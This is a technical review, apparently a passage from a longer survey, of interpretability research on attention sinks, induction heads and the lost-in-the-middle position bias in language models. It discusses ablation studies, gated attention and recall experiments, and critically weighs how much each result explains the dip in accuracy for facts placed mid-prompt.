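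If initial saliency and positional encoding are separate causes of the U, correcting both should work better than correcting either alone. Qiang and colleagues combined their scaling with two methods that adjust position information, SelfExtend and Yu and colleagues' change to a single channel. On 500 document questions, adding the scaling raised average accuracy in all eight combinations of model and method, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The largest gain on the lookup task was 3.4 points, in Qwen1.5-7B, but SelfExtend had already cut that model's accuracy from 99.1% to 62.7%, so the combination reached only 66.1%.

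Side effects on other tasks were small. On a benchmark of 16 long-text tasks, the average score rose by 0.3 points for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen.

### Tuning the first token head by head

Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroTuning*, do keep the total at one. They multiply the weight on the first token by a factor γ and rescale, which has the same effect as adding ln γ to its score before softmax. If the first token's original weight is a₀, every other weight becomes

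new weight = old weight / (1 + (γ − 1)a₀)

For a head with a₀ = 0.6, halving the first token's weight before rescaling (γ = 0.5) multiplies every other weight by 1.43, and doubling it multiplies them by 0.63. Han and colleagues describe halving as sharpening the model's focus. It widens the gaps between the content tokens' weights, but their ratios within a head stay the same, as with any change to a sink. A bias towards the middle could only come from tuning only some heads, or from what later layers do with the changed representations.

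Whether more or less attention to the first token helped depended on the task. Llama-3.1-8B classified the sentiment of film reviews more accurately with more attention on that token. With less attention on it, the model did better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, and on a test of logical reasoning. Scaling attention to the second, third, middle or last token in the same way gave smaller and less reliable improvements.

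The team also raised the first token's weight by half in one head at a time, which increased accuracy for some heads and reduced it for others. The full method adjusts only the larger of these two groups for each task, with a γ chosen on 500 labelled examples. In three models, this raised average accuracy by 4 to 13 points on seven classification tasks and by about 2 points on seven multiple-choice tests.

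On BoolQ, the task most like finding a fact in a passage, tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 69.6% to 82.4%. This gain is consistent with the sink taking attention away from content, but much of it probably came from getting the model to answer in the required way. When the prompt included one solved example, the unmodified model already scored 80.4%, and tuning added only 2 points. Results on other tasks also suggest that the unmodified models had trouble with the form of the answer. On the sentiment task, the unmodified model sometimes answered "neutral" when the only options were positive and negative. Qwen2-7B scored 13% on a task with two possible answers, far worse than guessing, and tuning brought it to 54%.

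Extreme settings show that the first token's share of attention affects more than task format. When the first token received almost no attention, the model tended to repeat a single answer in a loop, and when it received far too much, the model stopped following complex instructions. These failures fit the view that a model needs its attention sink, but they affect the whole output, so they don't show whether a fact's position in the prompt matters.

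None of the results compares different positions of the evidence in the prompt. The closest is a length test in which Han and colleagues inserted up to 300 irrelevant tokens between the first token and the task. On BoolQ, the tuned model's lead stayed at about 13 points at every length. Everything the model needed came after the filler, so the test varied the distance from the first token but never put a fact between two stretches of other text. Its prompts were also very short by the standards of lost-in-the-middle tests.

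The gains have not carried over well to another group's tests. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, ran ZeroTuning with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average over four text tasks rose from 56.2 to 56.8. For Qwen3-VL-8B, which also handles images, the average over four image tasks fell from 77.3 to 74.8, and two Gemma models lost more than a point each. Zhu and colleagues tried five factors, including 1.0, which leaves attention unchanged, so a well-chosen factor should have done no worse than no tuning. Either the choice of factor did not generalise or their version differs from the original in some other way. I would not read the 13-point gains as typical of changing the sink.

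Two other interventions change what the first token contributes without directly changing how much attention it receives. The first token normally carries no information about the prompt. Zhu and colleagues' own method lets it attend to the whole prompt in a single layer, so that later tokens can get a summary from it. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score from 77.3 to 78.6, and later tokens then attended less to the first token and more to the content. *SinkTrack* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) found that overwriting the first token's value vector with an average of the prompt made models produce meaningless output, while gently blending the information in raised scores. The value vector at the sink is usually tiny, and models evidently depend on it staying small.

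### Fine-tuning against the sink

*FocuSFT* starts from the idea that sinks also do harm during training. If most attention goes to the first few tokens while a model learns from a long text, the model gets little practice at using the content. The method, which the team applied to Qwen2.5-7B with 3,000 training conversations of up to 4,096 tokens, changes fine-tuning in two ways:

- At every training step, the team first trains a small set of temporary extra weights on the current conversation, which should help the model concentrate on the relevant parts. The permanent weights then learn with these in place, and the team discards the temporary ones.
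- During training, tokens in the context can attend to later context tokens as well as earlier ones. The first token is then no longer the only one that every other token can see, which should remove the pressure to form a sink.

At test time, the model uses the normal causal mask. The table shows its accuracy with each change separately and with both on BABILong, which asks questions about facts scattered through long stories.

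| Training | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 70.2 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| Temporary weights only | 82.4 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
| Both (FocuSFT) | 84.4 | 72.8 | 57.6 | 42.8 |

The full method gains 10 to 14 points, mostly from the temporary weights, which work well under an ordinary causal mask. Two-way attention, the part that targets the sink, made the model worse on its own, which the team attributes to training with one mask and testing with another. Combined with the temporary weights, two-way attention added 0.2 to 3.8 points.

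The team reports that the first five tokens' share of attention fell from 30.1% to 0.06%. That figure comes from one training conversation, and the accompanying attention maps show context tokens attending in both directions, which they do only in training. The sink could therefore return when the model is tested with the causal mask, and the accuracy gains might have occurred with a sink present.

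Results on BABILong's individual tasks further weaken the link to lost in the middle. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 37% to 67% on questions about the order of events and from 19% to 31% on questions that combine two facts. On questions that need a single fact, the closest match to the original lost-in-the-middle test, accuracy fell from 57% to 52%. The paper gives no results by position, so the gains could come from information anywhere in the text.

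### Whether the effect is specific to the middle

These experiments establish that attention to the first token affects how a model uses the rest of its prompt, but not that it causes the dip in accuracy for information in the middle. ZeroTuning changes the competition for attention between the sink and the content, but doesn't vary the position of the evidence. Qiang and colleagues do vary its position, but they strengthen attention to the sink and remove the competition. FocuSFT changes so many things at once that we can't attribute its gains to a weaker sink.

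*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* found that sink mass and position bias also varied independently across much smaller models, with about a million parameters. In small models trained on recall tasks, disrupting attention to the first token lowered recall across the whole list, while disrupting attention elsewhere lowered it only locally.

None of these studies directly tested the two-part explanation by lowering the first token's score only in the heads that retrieve the fact and comparing the gain at each position. The tools for this test already exist, since Bayram has identified retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and Han and colleagues' search for heads and scaling factors in the same model took 4 to 5 minutes on one GPU.

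## Experiments that disable induction heads

The two-part explanation also holds that induction heads fail to copy from the middle of a prompt. Researchers usually study a head by ablation, which means disabling it and seeing what the model can no longer do. Several teams have disabled induction heads, and their models mostly became much worse at copying. These results are hard to connect with the lost-in-the-middle effect, because disabling a head can only worsen performance where the head was working.

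### Removing one head in twenty

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, adapted a test from research on human memory. People asked to recall a list of words in any order tend to follow each word with one that was near it in the list. To look for a similar tendency in language models, the team put 500 frequent tokens in random order and then repeated the token from the middle of the list. They recorded the probability the model gave to each listed token as the next one, according to its lag, which is its position relative to the repeated token's first appearance. An induction head should favour the token right after that first appearance, at lag +1.

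The team trained GPT-2 models of two sizes, 124 and 353 million parameters. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability at lag +1 had risen roughly tenfold. They then disabled every head with an induction score above 0.01, about 5% of heads, and the preference for lag +1 disappeared. Disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect, especially in the models trained on more text.

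These heads also favoured recent tokens. Apart from the match itself, their attention scores rose towards the end of the list, generally more steeply in models with stronger positional encoding. The rise vanished in a model trained without positional encoding, though only six of that model's heads met the team's criterion. So position can affect the heads that copy, but in these small models it favoured the end of the list and did not produce a dip in the middle.

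### Copying from the middle of a list

The same group later ran the test on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Bajaj and colleagues used 500 common single-token English words and ended the prompt by repeating the 251st. The word to copy was the one that had followed it, the 252nd, almost exactly in the middle of the list. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders so that associations between words, such as "blue" and "sky", would cancel out.

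The researchers disabled up to 300 heads, starting with those that had the highest induction scores. For comparison, they disabled random heads from outside the top 300. The table gives the probability of the correct word in the instruction-tuned models.

| Model | 1 induction head removed | 100 induction heads removed | 1 random head removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00417 | 0.00018 | 0.00537 | 0.00589 |
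| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00354 | 0.00157 | 0.00496 | 0.01436 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04300 | 0.01424 | 0.04366 | 0.06869 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00065 | 0.00060 | 0.00066 | 0.00167 |

Removing 100 induction heads instead of one cut the probability of the correct word by 96% in Qwen, 67% in Mistral and 56% in Gemma, while removing random heads raised it. But all of these probabilities are low. An even spread over the 500 words would give each a probability of 0.002, and Qwen gave the correct word only about twice that. Llama barely changed because it had almost no preference for the correct word to begin with.

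Removing 20 random heads from Llama raised the probability of the correct word to 0.00968, about 15 times its starting value. The low starting value therefore does not mean that the induction heads had missed the match. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some other heads work against this kind of copying in the intact model. If so, a model can locate the right word in the middle of a prompt and still give it a low probability.

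Some of the results for the base models are less clear. In the base Gemma, removing 100 induction heads lowered the probability from about 0.07 to 0.002, but removing 100 random heads also lowered it, to 0.005. In the base models, removing 150 heads also gave nearly the same figures as removing 250, and removing 200 gave nearly the same figures as removing 300, for both induction heads and random heads. This is odd enough that the results beyond 100 heads deserve little weight.

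The most useful result for lost in the middle is that induction heads helped the models copy a word from the middle of the list. The intact instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral all favoured that word, and they favoured it much less without those heads. The team never moved the repeated word, so the heads might have worked even better at the ends. The prompt was also only 501 tokens long, far shorter than most prompts in which researchers have found a dip in the middle.

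In a second test, Bajaj and colleagues showed Llama and Qwen ten lists of 14 letters. A copy followed each of the first nine, and the model had to copy the tenth. They measured the probability that the model moved on to the correct next letter. With 50 induction heads removed, this probability fell from 0.98 to 0.28 in the instruction-tuned Llama and from 0.97 to zero in Qwen. With 50 random heads removed, it was 0.90 in Llama and 1.00 in Qwen. With 100 random heads removed, it fell to 0.21 and zero, so a drop after removing that many heads is little evidence about induction heads in particular. The list to copy always came last in the prompt, so this test did not vary its position either.

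### Repeated tokens and overlapping episodes

*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) did vary the position. It tested the same four families of transformer, as well as Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma, which have different architectures. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba are state-space models, which have no attention heads and compress all preceding input into a fixed-size state.

In the first experiment, the prompt repeated one token, the anchor, several times with random tokens in between, and ended with the anchor. A short example, with A as the anchor, is "A K P A R D A". Both K and R have followed A, so either is a reasonable prediction, and their probabilities show whether the model is more likely to repeat what followed the first A or the second.

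All seven models gave higher probability to the tokens that had followed an anchor, but the positions they favoured differed. Mistral favoured late occurrences, Falcon-Mamba favoured early ones, and RecurrentGemma had a U-shaped curve. Gemma favoured the middle when there were few repetitions and the end when there were many. The experiment measures how models distribute probability among equally good answers, so a low probability in the middle would not be a failure to retrieve. A model that favours the latest match might still find an earlier one if the prompt specifies it.

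The second experiment did require a specific match. The prompt contained five "episodes" of three tokens, such as BAH, CAF, XAM, GAD and RAP, with 200 random tokens between consecutive episodes. If the prompt ended with "XA", the correct continuation was M. A head that matched only the A would split its attention among five candidates, so the model also had to use the X. The four transformers and RecurrentGemma gave the correct token the highest probability for most episode positions. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, particularly for episodes near the end.

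According to the paper's abstract, retrieval is "reliably weakest" for episodes in the middle. In the results section, however, retrieval in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and RecurrentGemma was generally strongest near the end and weaker for earlier episodes, and the discussion also calls this a recency bias. If recency were the whole pattern, retrieval should be worst for the first episode, not the third. The tables can't show which description is right because they average over positions, and the results by position appear only in plots. Recency is the safer reading because the results section is more specific than the abstract, so the experiment is weak evidence for a dip in the middle.

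The team then disabled 1, 10, 50 or 100 induction heads in each transformer. In 13 of 16 comparisons on the repeated-anchor test, this lowered the average probability of the tokens after the anchors more than disabling random heads did. The three exceptions involved only 1 or 10 heads. The median difference was 0.000035, and the largest was 0.000226, in Llama with 100 heads disabled. The largest difference is well above the 0.000008 that an even guess over Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give each token. But these are changes in very unlikely predictions and would rarely alter what a model writes.

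In the five-episode test, disabling induction heads often spread the probability over the targets of the wrong episodes. The heads apparently help the model choose the right match from several candidates as well as copy it. Bajaj and colleagues plotted this damage separately for each episode, which is close to the comparison needed to study information loss from the middle of prompts, but they do not report whether the damage was greater at the ends or in the middle.

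They also suggest, but did not test, that attention sinks strengthen primacy by influencing which earlier occurrence the induction heads select. A sink scales down all later matches in a head equally, so any such influence would have to be indirect, perhaps through the representations of early tokens.

### Models without induction heads

State-space models have no heads to remove, so Bajaj and colleagues disabled channels, the individual numbers in the output of a state-space block. They ranked the channels by how strongly the probability of the correct token depended on them, then removed either the top channels or the same number of random ones. The table shows how much the probability of the tokens after the anchors fell in each case, in per cent. A negative number means that it rose.

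| Model | 1% top | 1% random | 5% top | 5% random | 10% top | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.8 | −91.7 | 98.4 | 6.2 | 94.2 | 58.3 |
| Falcon-Mamba | 11.2 | 35.7 | 92.6 | 11.0 | 90.4 | 38.5 |
| RecurrentGemma | −17.2 | 9.6 | 68.2 | 43.2 | 96.9 | 58.9 |

At removal rates of 5% or more, removing the top channels did more harm than removing random ones in every model. At 1%, removing random channels did more harm in two of the three models. The comparison is also less independent than the one for transformers, because the team chose the channels for their influence on the same prediction they then measured, whereas they found induction heads with a separate test.

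Falcon-Mamba's preference for early tokens shows that a model can have a position bias without attention sinks or induction heads, but not that such a model can have a U-shaped curve. RecurrentGemma had a U-shaped curve, but it is a hybrid that also uses attention over the latest 2,048 tokens, so attention might have caused the curve.

### From random tokens to ordinary language

Random tokens make copying easy to measure because they offer no clues from grammar or meaning. They may also make induction heads look more important than they are in ordinary use, where a model can use many other cues.

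*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) used tasks that needed more than exact copying. In one, the model received labelled examples of four-letter sequences and had to decide whether a new sequence repeated two letters, as in "X H X H". In another, it had to label pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The pair could be new, so the heads had to match words of the same kind.

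They disabled the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores, about 10 heads in Llama-3-8B, and compared this with disabling random heads from the same layers. In a narrower intervention, they left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that followed an earlier token similar to the current one, which is the attention that defines an induction head. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 50% on the letter task and 25% on the word task, which had four labels.

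| Model and task | Intact | Induction heads disabled | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, words | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 76.5 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
| InternLM2-20B, words | 77.3 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 76.8 |

Blocking the pattern did about as much damage as disabling the heads, which is strong evidence that these heads contribute through induction rather than some other function. In InternLM2, blocking the pattern did slightly more damage, perhaps because a head that can't attend to the right token copies a wrong one.

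The effect extended to ordinary language. Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether a sentence was subjective when the prompt included ten solved examples. Disabling 1% of the model's heads reduced this improvement by 64% when they were induction heads and by 12% when they were chosen at random.

Later work has qualified the conclusion that induction heads are essential for learning from examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that this ability depends mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, especially in larger models. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, so the two groups are easy to confuse.

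Larger models may have ways to copy without induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance on synthetic sequences after all their induction heads were removed. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but still did better than chance. Crosbie and Shutova point out that disabling one mechanism can't show whether it is the only one.

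*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) found that disabling induction heads made models worse at predicting later tokens in natural web text. The effect was larger in models that reuse their layers than in an ordinary transformer. The paper groups its results by the position of the predicted token, so they show how much the model benefits from more preceding text, but not which part of that text it used.

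None of these natural-language experiments varied the position of the useful information. Crosbie and Shutova's examples were spread through the prompt, and the model could learn the task from any of them. Answering a question from one passage in a long prompt is a different problem, and the ablations of retrieval heads described earlier are more relevant to it.

### What disabling a head replaces

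Disabling a head means replacing its output, and the choice of replacement can change the result. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, while mean ablation uses the head's average output and so removes only what the head adds in response to a particular prompt. Later layers may depend on that average, so zero ablation may break the model even if the head does nothing specific to the task. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that a large effect of zero ablation therefore shows only that the model does not work properly when the head's output is removed completely.

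Crosbie and Shutova used mean ablation, with averages from 500 samples of ordinary English text, so their results are less open to this objection. Bajaj and colleagues mostly used zero ablation in their test with 500 words. When they tried mean ablation, it reduced copying less. Unlike Crosbie and Shutova, they replaced a head's attention scores with their mean, so the head attended equally to every word in the list. Such a head still passes on a little information about the correct word, which might explain part of the weaker effect.

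Ablation can also interfere with the attention sink. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) leaves the start token untouched because heads may attend to it when no other token stands out. Disabling early heads at the first token too could change that token's representation and weaken the sink in later layers. The weakened sink might then make the model copy badly, even if the induction heads in those layers are intact. Apart from this effect, zero and mean ablation should differ little for heads that usually attend to the sink, because their average output is probably close to zero.

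Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, corrected a mistake in an existing program that was supposed to disable single heads in GPT-2. The program set numbers to zero after the model had mixed the outputs of all the heads, so it removed part of every head's output instead of all of one head's output. The model's task was to continue a list of four words that had appeared once before. After the correction, none of the five heads that mattered most were among the five that the faulty version had picked.

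The corrected ranking also shows why a large effect isn't enough to identify a copying head. Removing one of the top five heads lowered the probability of the correct word by about a third on average, far more than removing a random head did. But three of the five were in the first layer, which is too early for a standard induction head. They may supply something that copying depends on, and they may also matter for many tasks, since Huang found no reliable evidence that their effect was specific to copying.

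### Why needing a head differs from the head failing

Disabling induction heads and measuring the effect on recall at a single position cannot show whether the heads are the reason a model loses facts from the middle of a prompt, however large the effect. Suppose one model stores those facts poorly but has heads that copy equally well from every position, while another stores them well but has heads that attend too little to the middle. Disabling the heads would stop both models from copying.

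Comparing positions would help. As explained earlier, if the heads already fail in the middle, removing them should do more damage at the ends. But this prediction is only safe if the ablation removes nearly all of the copying. In Liu's experiments with secret codes, Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss rose steeply only once the weight on the correct sentence fell below about 0.35. Suppose that the heads give a fact a weight of 0.8 at the ends and 0.4 in the middle, and that a partial ablation halves both:

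| Position of the fact | Weight before | Weight after | Likely effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends | 0.8 | 0.4 | Little change |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.2 | Large loss |

The ablation does more damage in the middle, although the heads were weaker there from the start. The opposite error is possible if a model already gets nearly every question about the middle wrong, because accuracy there has little room to fall, whatever the cause of the errors. Removing more heads reduces the first problem, but it also increases the general damage, as Bajaj and colleagues found with 100 random heads. Researchers therefore need to measure what the heads do in the intact model as well as what happens when they are removed.

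### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have followed the same copying heads while a fact moves through a long, natural prompt, and then corrected those heads to see whether the answer returns. Such an experiment could go as follows:

1. Place a fact at ten positions in a natural document of, say, 30,000 tokens. Keep the questions that the model answers correctly when the fact is at an end and wrongly when it is in the middle.
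2. Use separate questions to find the heads that copy the answer when the model gets it right.
3. At each position, record the scores before softmax that these heads give to the fact, the first token and the strongest rival.
4. Put the fact in the middle again and raise its score in these heads to the level it had at the end. In a separate run, lower only the score of the first token.

If raising the fact's attention score restored most of the lost answers, weak matching by the induction heads would be a likely cause of the lower accuracy in the middle. If lowering the first token's score also restored them, the sink would probably be contributing. If neither worked, the model might have stored the fact poorly, or a different answer might have outscored the correct one in a later layer. Hsieh and Yu and their colleagues have shown that more attention to the middle can improve accuracy there,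 but they changed attention without first isolating the induction heads.

Most of the methods needed for the missing experiment already exist. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models counted pieces of information scattered through a long text. Disabling selected retrieval heads at the end of the question changed the count by 54.5% of the true number in a Qwen model, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers. The study also replaced the relevant text with ordinary text, then restored the original representations to test the effect. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) provides a way to steer attention towards a chosen part of a prompt, such as passages 4 to 25 of 30. This would increase attention to the middle whether or not any head had lost the fact there, so the experiment needs a more precise correction.

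Restoring a disabled head's output also needs controls, because the repair can work for a reason other than the one proposed. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, disabled five heads that Qwen2.5-7B needed for sums with clock times. Restoring the most important head's normal output while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the damage caused by removing it. This suggested that the head signaled which operation to perform. But when Quirke moved the heads' output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the model's score for the addition answer rose no more than in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The model needed the heads' output, but that output apparently did not carry the instruction to add.

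For a fact in the middle of a prompt, the equivalent controls would be to raise the attention score of a passage without the answer by the same amount, and to raise the fact's score in other heads of the same layers. If either change helped as much as raising the fact's score in the copying heads, low scores in those heads would not be a good explanation of the dip in accuracy.

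## Models trained from scratch and models built without sinks

A trained language model has attention sinks, copying heads and habits learned from its training text, so it is hard to separate the causes of the dip in accuracy in the middle of a prompt. Some researchers therefore train small transformers on tasks that require information from known positions, or build models whose heads have little need for a sink. If sinks make models lose information from the middle of a prompt, a model without sinks should have a flatter accuracy curve.

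### Two recall tasks that produce a U together

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, argue that position bias reflects what training asks a model to retrieve. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and a Llama-3.2 model with a billion parameters from random starting weights, without any natural text. Each model saw 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns, 25 times over, and learned one of three tasks:

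- Free recall: output every word on the list, in any order.
- Running span: output only the last n words, where n varies from 1 to 7 and a marker after the list gives its value.
- Combined: do both for the same list.

The tasks differ in how often they test each position. Free recall tests every word once. If all values of n are equally likely, running span tests the last word in every trial, the seventh from last in one trial out of seven, and the first 57 words never. In the combined task, the last word therefore counts twice, and the first and 30th words count once each.

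After training on free recall alone, all three models recalled nearly every word, regardless of its position in the list. Training on running span alone produced a recency effect, meaning better recall of words near the end. When trained on both tasks, the two GPT-2 models had a U-shaped accuracy curve, with a dip in the middle of the list. Since the same architecture recalled the middle almost perfectly after training on free recall alone, neither the causal mask nor the sink makes this dip unavoidable for lists of this length. Llama still recalled nearly every word after training on both tasks, but it now began its answers with words from either end of the list.

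A second set of tasks was closer to ordinary text prediction. The model saw a list of 64 random symbols, then a short stretch of the same list, and had to continue it. Induction heads do this kind of lookup. When the stretch came equally often from every part of the list, the models copied almost perfectly. When each trial added a second question, usually about the last few symbols, the GPT-2 models had a pronounced dip in the middle and Llama had a much smaller one. So how well these models copied from the middle depended on the mix of questions in training. The team did not look for induction heads, so the results don't show whether they caused the dip.

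### Where the advantage at the start comes from

The training tasks directly explain why the models recall the last words better than the middle ones, but not why they also recall the first words better, because none of the tasks requires the first words more often than the middle ones.

*Make Position Uninformative* (2026) describes an ideal reader, which gives each passage the correct probability of holding the answer, given everything in the prompt. Standard training pushes a model towards these probabilities. Position affects them only if it helped to predict the answer during training. Suppose the answer was in the last passage three times as often as in the first. If both passages look equally relevant, the ideal reader gives the last one a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. If the wording alone makes the first passage 100 times as likely as the last, position hardly matters, and the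 first gets 100/(100 + 3), or 97%. If the answer was equally common in every position during training, the ideal reader ignores order.

By that standard, free recall should produce no primacy, yet the models Salvatore and colleagues trained on it tended to start with the first word and continue in list order. Their accuracy was too close to perfect to show whether they also remembered early words better. The researchers therefore trained two other architectures on the same task. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a running state, recalled the start of the list almost perfectly and later words less well. T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, recalled words about equally well from all positions and was about equally likely to start anywhere in the list.

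Salvatore and colleagues conclude that primacy appears only when the task demands the whole list and the model processes text in one direction. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested one model of each type and the models differ in many ways. Sinks cannot explain the recurrent network's primacy, however, because it has no self-attention layers for them to form in.

The paper also describes the U-shaped curve as an optimal adaptation to the training tasks. That explanation fits recency better than primacy. The target words were in random order during training, so a model that matched its targets would start recall anywhere in the list, as T5 did. GPT-2's tendency to start at the beginning looks more like a side effect of its architecture.

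The study also did not measure how often ordinary training text requires information from the start, middle or end of a long context. The experiments show that a mix of demands can produce a dip in small models, but the explanation still applies to large language models only by analogy.

*Make Position Uninformative* tests the idea more directly by further training existing models. It puts the answer passage in a random slot among 20 and shuffles the distractors. The training target is the model's own answer when given only the answer passage. The paper reports that this flattens the lost-in-the-middle curve. This training leaves the softmax and the causal mask in place, so measuring the sink before and after would be useful. If the sink remained while the dip disappeared, a sink alone would not be enough to cause a dip.

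### Disrupting the layers that contain sinks

Salvatore and colleagues also tested what the sinks in their own models do. They selected layers where the average attention to the first token exceeded 0.8 and applied dropout, which randomly sets part of the attention there to zero.

In free recall, accuracy fell along the whole list, most of all for the first word. Running span hardly changed. In the combined task, both GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped recall curve because the start of the list lost its advantage, and recall also fell elsewhere, with no recovery in the middle. When the models had to continue a list of symbols, with questions drawn from every part of it, the GPT-2 models again lost accuracy near the beginning, while Llama showed no significant loss.

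These results go against the idea that a sink lowers accuracy in the middle by drawing attention away from it, because disrupting the sink should then have raised that accuracy. They are compatible with a sink improving recall of the start, which can deepen the dip relative to the start without lowering accuracy in the middle.

However, dropout on a whole attention layer also disrupts every other head in it, including any that copy words. The unchanged running-span scores make general damage less likely, but that task requires at most seven recent words and may depend on fewer layers. A better control would have applied the same dropout to an equal number of layers without sinks.

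The more specific test mentioned earlier disrupted attention at one position at a time in GPT-2 Small. Recall fell along the whole list only when the disruption was at the first token, so that token affects recall of more than the words near it.

The paper is inconsistent about Llama. It reports a significant drop in free recall for all three models, but a section later it calls the effect on Llama negligible. Llama is the largest model and the closest to current designs, so we can't assume that the GPT-2 results hold for larger models.

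### Gated attention

A model that never forms a strong sink avoids the damage that comes from disrupting one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained such models by adding a gate after softmax:

gated output = head output × σ(token representation × learned matrix)

The function σ gives numbers between 0 and 1, and the token is the one the head is currently updating. A head with nothing to contribute can close its gate instead of attending to the first token.

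The table compares versions of a model that has 15 billion parameters and uses about 2.5 billion of them for each token. It gives each version's average gate value, share of attention on the first token, average size of the largest activation in each layer, and perplexity.

| Version | Gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
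| A gate for each number in each head's output | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One gate for each head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Gates shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Gates on the values instead of the output | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| The same gate values for every token | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Gates that can't close below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The sink almost vanished only when each head had its own gate that depended on the current token and could nearly close. The resting-place view predicts this, and the sizes of the outputs also fit it. In the gated model, the average size of a head's output was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, close to the size in the model without gates. Both the gate and the sink seem to keep the output small.

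Gating the values cut the largest activation by almost 90%, but the first token still received 30% of attention. Large activations help produce sinks in GPT-2 and Llama, as described earlier, but a model can evidently have a substantial sink without such large activations.

To test long prompts, Qiu and colleagues used models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, in which gating also removed the sink. They first trained the models to read 32,000 tokens, then extended the context window to 128,000 with YaRN, a method that rescales the rotary encoding. The table shows scores on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks such as finding hidden facts.

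| Model | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, before YaRN | 88.9 | 85.9 | 83.2 | 79.5 | – | – |
| Gate, before YaRN | 90.6 | 87.1 | 84.6 | 79.8 | – | – |
| No gate, after YaRN | 82.9 | 71.5 | 61.2 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.7 |
| Gate, after YaRN | 88.1 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |

The gated model's 27-point lead at 128,000 tokens is weaker evidence that sinks damage long-range recall than it appears, because most of the lead seems to come from tolerating the change in positional encoding. The model without gates lost more than 40 points at 32,000 tokens just from the YaRN extension, though it had handled that length well before. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model with a sink uses it to adjust how attention is distributed, and that the sink can't adapt to a changed encoding without further training.

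Before the extension, the gated model led by only 0.3 to 1.7 points, and Qiu and colleagues infer that sinks may not hurt long-context performance within the training length. The small lead also limits how much the sink could have lowered accuracy in the middle of the prompt. If the sink had lowered accuracy by 15 points in the middle third, removing it should have raised the average by about 5 points, assuming the facts were spread evenly. A gain that large in the middle would fit the small lead only if accuracy fell elsewhere.

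The study does not report accuracy by position. A higher average could come from better recall at every position, so it is not evidence that accuracy depends less on position.

### Sinks that move somewhere else

Other models keep the sink but take it off the first token, as Gu and colleagues did with their extra slot. Here each head learns the slot's score directly, as a number b:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

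Some models have a learned slot that takes part of the attention, so the weights on real tokens add up to less than one. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tested this design in models with 124 million parameters, on texts of 1,024 tokens. Attention to the first token fell from 6% to 0.5%, and the difference moved to the slot. The first token's value vector, which was shrunken in the ordinary model, returned to nearly normal size. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with this design, the slot takes 34% to 48% of the attention.

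A fact in the prompt loses the same attention weight whether a token or an empty slot takes it. In the earlier example with 1,000 tokens, a relevant token with a score of 8 got a weight of 0.37 when the first token scored 8.3. It would get the same weight if the first token scored 0 and the slot's score b were 8.3. If competition with the sink makes models lose facts, a model with a learned slot should therefore lose them too, even though it has no sink at the first token. Testing how well such a model recalls facts at different positions would show whether the first token itself has a special role, but not whether the lost attention matters.

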